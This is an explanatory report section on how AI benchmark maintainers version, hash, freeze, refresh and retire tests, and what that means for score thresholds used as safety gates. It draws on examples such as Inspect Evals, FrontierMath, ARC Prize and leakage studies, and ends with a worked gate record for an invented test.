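A developer's threshold can stop working as a gate even if the developer never changes it, because the test's maintainers may change the questions, the time limit or the scoring code. Many maintainers have written rules for such changes, but the rules differ on which changes make old and new scores incomparable, who decides, how to label old results, whether to re-run old systems and when to retire a test.

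### Inspect Evals' two-part version numbers

Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made evaluations mentioned earlier, has one of the clearest schemes. Its *Task Versioning* gives every task a version of the form N-X, where N is a number and X is a letter. The number goes up when a change could make the same model score differently. The letter advances when a change could break the code people use to run the test. New evaluations start at 1-A.

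If a maintainer rewrites the prompt of a task at version 3-D, the task becomes 4-D, and nobody should assume that scores from versions 3 and 4 are comparable. If the maintainer instead renames a setting from `max_toks` to `max_tokens`, the task becomes 3-E. Scripts that use the old name will fail until someone updates them, but the scores remain comparable. One update can change both the number and the letter, and neither ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-D but not 2-A. The owner of a gate therefore needs to act only when the number changes.

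Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the example of MLE-bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 the benchmark went from version 3-A to 4-B. The number rose because the time limit for each item increased to six minutes, and the letter presumably changed because users could now configure the processor and memory. If someone tests GPT-4o on version 3, upgrades the library and then tests GPT-5 on version 4, the extra time could explain some or all of GPT-5's lead.

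The evaluator can either re-run GPT-4o on version 4 or run GPT-5 on version 3. Re-running old models is usually better for tracking a trend, because the series can continue on the improved test. But if a gate's threshold was set on version 3, new models should take version 3 until the owner has chosen a threshold for version 4.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to run an earlier version of a task. The evaluator finds the last commit before the change, installs it and checks that the version is correct. In the sample output, GPT-4o wins a medal in 31.8% of competitions on version 4-B and 18.2% on version 3-A. Inspect Evals attributes the lower scores to the shorter time limit, but the gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

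Reinstalling an old version of a benchmark's code doesn't always restore the old test. MLE-bench moved to version 3-A because one competition, about right whales, had become unavailable and the maintainers had to skip it. Anyone who reinstalls the previous version will presumably find the same data missing. The owner of a gate should keep a copy of the data as well as the code.

Inspect Evals treats runs with the same version number as comparable, but their setups can still differ. Version 4-B of MLE-bench, for example, lets users choose the processor and memory. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment showed that such resources can change a score, so a gate on MLE-bench version 4 would need to specify them too.

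A task's version number can also rise when the task hasn't changed, because tasks in the same evaluation share a changelog and change version together. This error is less serious, since an unnecessary re-run costs money but doesn't lead to a wrong decision.

### Numbers, rounds and changelogs

EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, gives each task a single version number and prints it beside the score. Its maintainers raise the number when a change affects scoring. A single number is simpler than Inspect Evals' scheme and works just as well for a gate, as long as people publish the number with the score.

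*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether a new version, a different harness or chance explains the disagreement.

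Epoch AI explains its changes to FrontierMath in a dated changelog. Version 1.1.0 increased the token budget tenfold. Version 1.1.1 let a run succeed even if 2% of the problems failed to complete. Versions 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 upgraded the underlying software, and version 1.1.4 corrected faulty problems. The explanations are useful, but the version numbers alone could mislead a reader because the last digit changed both for a routine software upgrade and for corrections that altered models' scores.

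After raising the token budget, Epoch AI retested only a selection of recent, high-performing models. This saved money, and the skipped models' scores would probably have changed little, since weaker models had less to gain, but a chart of all the models then mixes scores from two budgets. When Epoch AI corrected a public problem in January 2026, it left the scores on the public set unchanged because that set is only for illustration. A developer with a gate on the public set would have been relying on scores from the uncorrected version.

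Some exceptions apply only to a single run, so the test suite's version number doesn't record them. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. The model scored 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had solved all eight. That is unlikely, but a 10% threshold would need a rule for handling connection errors.

MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of tests for the speed of AI hardware and software, in rounds, aiming for two a year for training models and two for running them. Submissions to the closed division must use a fixed model, preprocessing and quality target. A later round can change these, so a claim about MLPerf needs to name the round and the division. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allows people to use the MLPerf name only to represent their scores accurately. The name is a registered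 trademark, which gives MLCommons a means of enforcement that most maintainers lack.

MLCommons also lets a review committee waive a correction that would change performance by less than 2% in total and wouldn't meaningfully affect the ranking, provided the submitter fixes the fault next time. This makes sense for a competition, but at a pass/fail gate, a 2% fault could change the result for a system that passes by 1%.

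Government guidance has so far left these decisions to maintainers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices meant to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. Adoption is voluntary, so even a detailed rule on versions wouldn't be binding.

### Hashes and checks that block a report

A version number works only if someone notices that a change matters. Some newer benchmarks use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, so software can detect a change that nobody reported.

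*DetourBench* (2026) tests how directly an AI agent finds the information it needs. Each of its 25 tasks is a map of records and actions, and a program searches the whole map for the smallest number of steps that leads to success. An agent that succeeds gets an efficiency score:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{smallest possible number of steps}}{\text{steps the agent took}}$$

The smallest number of steps needed to complete a map sets an exact ceiling for that map only. In one task the minimum is nine steps, so an agent that takes 12 scores 0.75. Deleting one section of the map would raise the minimum to ten, and the same 12 steps would score 0.83. *DetourBench* therefore freezes the map and the minimum together. It stores a hash of each, attaches both hashes to every run and checks them again before reporting any result. The software fails closed, meaning that it produces no analysis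 if a hash doesn't match, if the step budget changed during a run or if a run is missing.

Any repair creates a new version and voids the earlier runs. Repeating them is expensive, but small faults can have large effects. During development, the scoring code rejected answers whose citations were correct but formatted differently, producing 38 wrong marks in 61 inspected runs.

A hash only detects changes to the files it covers. *DetourBench* also freezes its prompt, but only the map and the minimum have hashes. Six of the 25 tasks ran with a later version of the prompt, and every hash still matched. *DetourBench* discloses this and repeats the analysis without the six tasks. The ranking by success didn't change, and the ranking by efficiency changed only for two models that were almost tied. A gate depends on a score, not just a ranking, so its owner should hash the prompt as well.

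Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, also tie a score to the company that serves the model. They ran the same model weights through two providers on 128 business tasks and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. The first provider accepted only four images per request, although some tasks needed 13. The second advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but stopped at 32,768. A threshold of 50 would have failed the model with one provider and passed it with the other, although a leaderboard would list both as the same model.

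The software writes a plan for each run that lists the tasks, exact requests, system configuration, data and harness, then hashes the plan. An evaluator can add work to an existing run only if the new plan has the same hash. Even a difference that everyone considers harmless forces a new run, and nobody can replace the result of a single task.

The ban on replacing single results stops evaluators from cheating by rerunning only the failed tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, rerunning its failures once and keeping the new successes raises its expected score from 50% to 75%, even though the model has not changed.

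Exact matching is a better trigger than MLCommons' 2% tolerance, because the tolerance can't be applied until someone has measured the effect of a change. But exact matching is too strict as a final judgement, since correcting a typo in a comment can change a hash without affecting any score. A sensible gate owner would have the software stop the process and a person decide whether to continue.

Other maintainers limit the damage by versioning only the parts that change. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in power grids, lists the changes that require a new version, including changes to labels, categories, metrics and the division of data into training and test sets. Adding a new grid may leave existing results unchanged. Version 1.1.0 changed the data for tests of transfer between grids, so those results are labelled 1.1.0 and the rest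 are still labelled 1.0.0.

This works partly because Oelhaf and colleagues define no overall score. If a gate used the average of all the parts, changing one part would change the average, even though most of the results would keep their old labels.

Software can also freeze a test set automatically, so nobody has to decide when. BC Gov's *Benchmarking System Guide* describes a system for testing document-processing software. It locks the dataset when the first run begins, and anyone who wants to edit the documents afterwards has to create a new version.

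The grader may be the hardest part of a test suite to freeze. A correct answer can often take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising them are language models. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether a database query answers the user's question. The judgements matched those of human experts in 91.8% of cases with o3 as the judge, 86.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84.6% with DeepSeek-R1. The metric's name therefore includes the judge and its date, as in "o3-2504". If a company withdraws a judge that it hosts, nobody can run the same test again, even with the same questions.

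The schemes compare as follows on the first four questions:

| | What breaks comparability | Who decides | Old results | Old systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | Anything that could change the same model's score | Whoever makes the change | Keep their version in the log | Evaluators re-run them or stay on the old version |
| Epoch AI | No separate marker; all listed changes get a number | Epoch AI | Remain on a page marked "v1, old" | Epoch AI re-runs a selection |
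| *DetourBench* | Any repair or hash mismatch | Software for the hashed files, the authors for the rest | Become void | The authors re-run them on the final version |
| Stenstrom and colleagues | Any difference in the run plan | Software | Stand as separate runs | They need a complete new run |
| Oelhaf and colleagues | Changes on a written list | The maintainers | Keep their label if unaffected | Only affected tests need new runs |

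### Evidence that fixed tests leak

The main objection to freezing a test is that its scores stay comparable but gradually lose their meaning. Questions spread across the internet and into training data, and developers learn what scores well. After a few years, the unchanged test may mostly measure memorization.

Researchers can check for leakage by writing new questions that resemble the old ones. In 2024, a team at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match the public GSM8K set. Some families of models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost very little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. These models are now obsolete, but the study showed that leakage can affect some models much more than others, which is worse for a ranking or a gate than if all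 scores rose equally.

A lower score on new questions could also mean that they are harder, as happened with the ImageNet replication. The GSM1k team compared human success rates and the number of steps in each solution to make this explanation less likely. LiveCodeBench, another project from 2024, instead collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that appeared after August 2023, which suggests that it had trained on some of the earlier ones.

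A second model helps to separate leakage from difficulty. Suppose model A may have trained on the old problems, while model B finished training before either set appeared. Then

$$\text{leakage} \approx (A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}})-(B_{\text{old}}-B_{\text{new}})$$

If A falls from 60% to 45% and B falls from 40% to 35%, about five points of A's fall probably come from harder problems and the other ten from leakage. Comparing log-odds would make the estimate more accurate.

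Later work found the same problem in newer tests, including SWE-bench Verified. MathArena, a 2025 project that tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after they take place, reported strong signs of leakage in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

How quickly a test decays is less certain. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, cite the 2024 LiveBench paper for a shelf life of six to twelve months. This is plausible for a popular public test, but it can't apply equally to every model, because a model that finished training before the test existed can't have learned the answers in training, no matter how old its score is.

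Leakage raises scores, so a permitting gate may let through a model that has only memorized the answers, while a ruling-out gate will raise false alarms. A leaked test is therefore less dangerous as a ruling-out gate, but it saturates sooner.

A test can saturate without leakage. On eight of *DetourBench*'s 25 tasks, all five models succeeded in all three attempts. Their efficiency scores still differed, so a new metric can sometimes keep a saturated test useful. But a gate on the success rate can't simply switch to efficiency, because the two measure different things.

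### Private sets

Keeping questions secret slows leakage. ARC Prize divides its puzzles into public tasks, a Semi-Private set for testing commercial models and a Private set that only a few trusted parties can use. Testing commercial models usually means sending the Semi-Private tasks to outside servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to keep no data and bans web search during these tests, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

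ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap between public and Semi-Private scores as a possible sign that the Semi-Private tasks have become exposed. But the gap also narrows when scores approach 100%. In the o3 results from December 2024, it was 7.1 points with six samples per task and 4.0 points with 1,024. Both results came from the same model, so leakage can't explain the change. The gap in log-odds was about 0.43 both times, so ARC Prize could avoid this false signal by tracking log-odds.

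Whether a leak widens or narrows the gap between public and private scores also depends on the test. ARC-AGI-3's public games are harder than its Semi-Private ones, so models should score higher on the Semi-Private set. If the Semi-Private games leaked, that gap would widen.

When outside teams submit systems for verification, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the results on the public and Semi-Private sets differ by no more than ten points for ARC-AGI-1, three for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. These limits are reasonable for detecting a system tuned to the public tasks, but they are too loose for moving a threshold from one set to another. A system could pass the check with 60% on the Semi-Private ARC-AGI-3 games and 46% on the public ones.

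Governments have started to offer secret tests as well. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes AITE, a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because the programme starts with only a few datasets.

When a test is secret, outsiders can't look for mistakes in it. FrontierMath's private problems contained errors for more than a year before Epoch AI's audit found them. Stenstrom and colleagues also keep their 128 tasks secret, and they withhold one provider's name because its terms prohibit benchmarking. A maintainer can partly address this problem by publishing a hash of the private test on the first day. An auditor who later gets access can then confirm that nobody has changed the questions, but can't use the hash to check whether the answers are right.

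### Dated snapshots and what they cost

Maintainers can add fresh questions and still keep a fixed test by issuing dated snapshots. Each snapshot stays unchanged as the benchmark is updated, and a threshold applies to one specific snapshot. LiveBench, which draws on recent competitions, papers and news, labels its releases by date. LiveCodeBench numbers its releases, and evaluators can also select problems by publication date.

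A new release of a test set can still contain mostly old problems. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, but 880 of them were already in the fifth. Suppose a model has memorised many of the old problems and scores 80% on them, but only 50% on the 175 new ones. Its score on the sixth release would be 75%, which hides most of the difference. A gate on only the new problems would avoid this, but with so few problems the score's standard error is almost four points.

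Before each snapshot can be used for a gate, someone also has to check the answer keys, give the questions to human experts, and run anchor systems on the old and new snapshots. At ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run, re-running 20 older models after each refresh could cost $200,000, not counting expert fees.

The errors in linking add up as well. Suppose each link between one snapshot and the next has a random error of two points. After nine refreshes, the typical error in a threshold carried along the whole chain is

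$$2\sqrt{9} = 6 \text{ points}$$

Maintainers can reduce this drift by keeping one early snapshot secret and occasionally running new systems on it. But every use on a company's servers exposes the snapshot a little more.

Some problems have no good solution yet. Companies withdraw old models, so maintainers can't always re-run the anchors. Nobody can prove that a private test hasn't leaked. A refreshed test may drift towards questions that are easy to collect and mark, and if that changes the skill being measured, converting scores between snapshots can't correct for it.

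### When to retire a test

Written rules for retirement are rarer than rules for versions. ARC Prize comes close to having one, as it plans a new benchmark roughly every year so that the newest models face less exposed tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified only after an audit found serious faults, and Epoch AI replaced the original FrontierMath for the same reason. Reuel and colleagues include a field for whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded, but it stays empty unless someone volunteers the information.

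Gilda and Gilda propose that every score should have an expiry date, after which readers would treat it as uncertain but not disproved. Scores would expire after a few weeks for some kinds of evidence and after months for others. Their position paper doesn't test these periods. They also recognise that a team could re-run the same test just to renew the date. If the test had leaked, a new run would make the score look current without making it more informative.

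Retirement conditions tied to evidence would be harder to game. A test's owner could promise to stop using it when a leakage check finds that scores drop by more than five points on fresh questions, or when the leading models score within the margin of error of the ceiling set by label errors. A review date would still be useful in case nobody looks for this evidence.

When a public leaderboard retires a benchmark, a gate that uses it shouldn't automatically end. The gate's owner may need several months to prepare a replacement, and needs an archive of the old test's data, code and settings to keep the gate running in the meantime.

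### A worked gate record

Suppose a developer treats a model as too weak to troubleshoot dangerous laboratory work if it scores well below experts on LabFix, an invented test. The record for this ruling-out gate might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | LabFix, all 400 questions |
| Version | 2-A, snapshot of 1 October 2026 |
| Hash | SHA-256 code of one archive with the questions, keys, prompts and scoring code |
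| Harness | Inspect, at a stated saved state of the code; standard prompt; no web access |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens and ten minutes per question; one attempt |
| Threshold | The upper end of the model's 95% confidence interval must be below 62% |
| Reason for the threshold | Four points below the experts' average |
| Human baseline | 66%, from 12 virologists who each answered 100 of the questions under the same rules, giving three answers per question |
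| Label-error ceiling | About 94%, from three faulty keys in a random sample of 50 questions |
| At a comparability break | The new version can't clear a model until the owner resets the threshold. If only the keys or scoring code changed, or questions were removed, regrade the saved answers of models and experts. Otherwise, run both again. |
| If nobody resets the threshold within 60 days | Treat new models as above it |
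| Review | 1 April 2027, or earlier if there is evidence of leakage |
| Who may change the record | A named safety committee, which must publish its reasons |

A model answers 228 of the 400 questions correctly, or 57%. The upper end of its confidence interval is 61.9%, so the model narrowly passes the gate.

An audit then removes 20 faulty questions and corrects the keys to 12 others. The hash changes, the version becomes 3-A and the gate stops clearing models. Since the remaining questions are the same, the developer can regrade the saved answers. The model loses four correct answers with the removed questions. On the 12 questions with new keys, it goes from one correct answer to nine. Its new score is

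$$\frac{228-4-1+9}{380} = 61.1\%$$

The upper end of the model's interval is now 66.0%, so the model would look dangerous under the old threshold of 62%, even though its answers haven't changed.

The experts' answers need regrading too. The experts originally averaged the equivalent of 264 correct answers out of 400. They lose four correct answers with the removed questions and go from one correct answer to ten on the corrected questions, which raises their average to 269 out of 380, or 70.8%. The threshold is four points below that, at 66.8%, and the model is still narrowly clear of it. If the developer had kept only the experts' overall average of 66%, it would have had to retest them or guess the new threshold.
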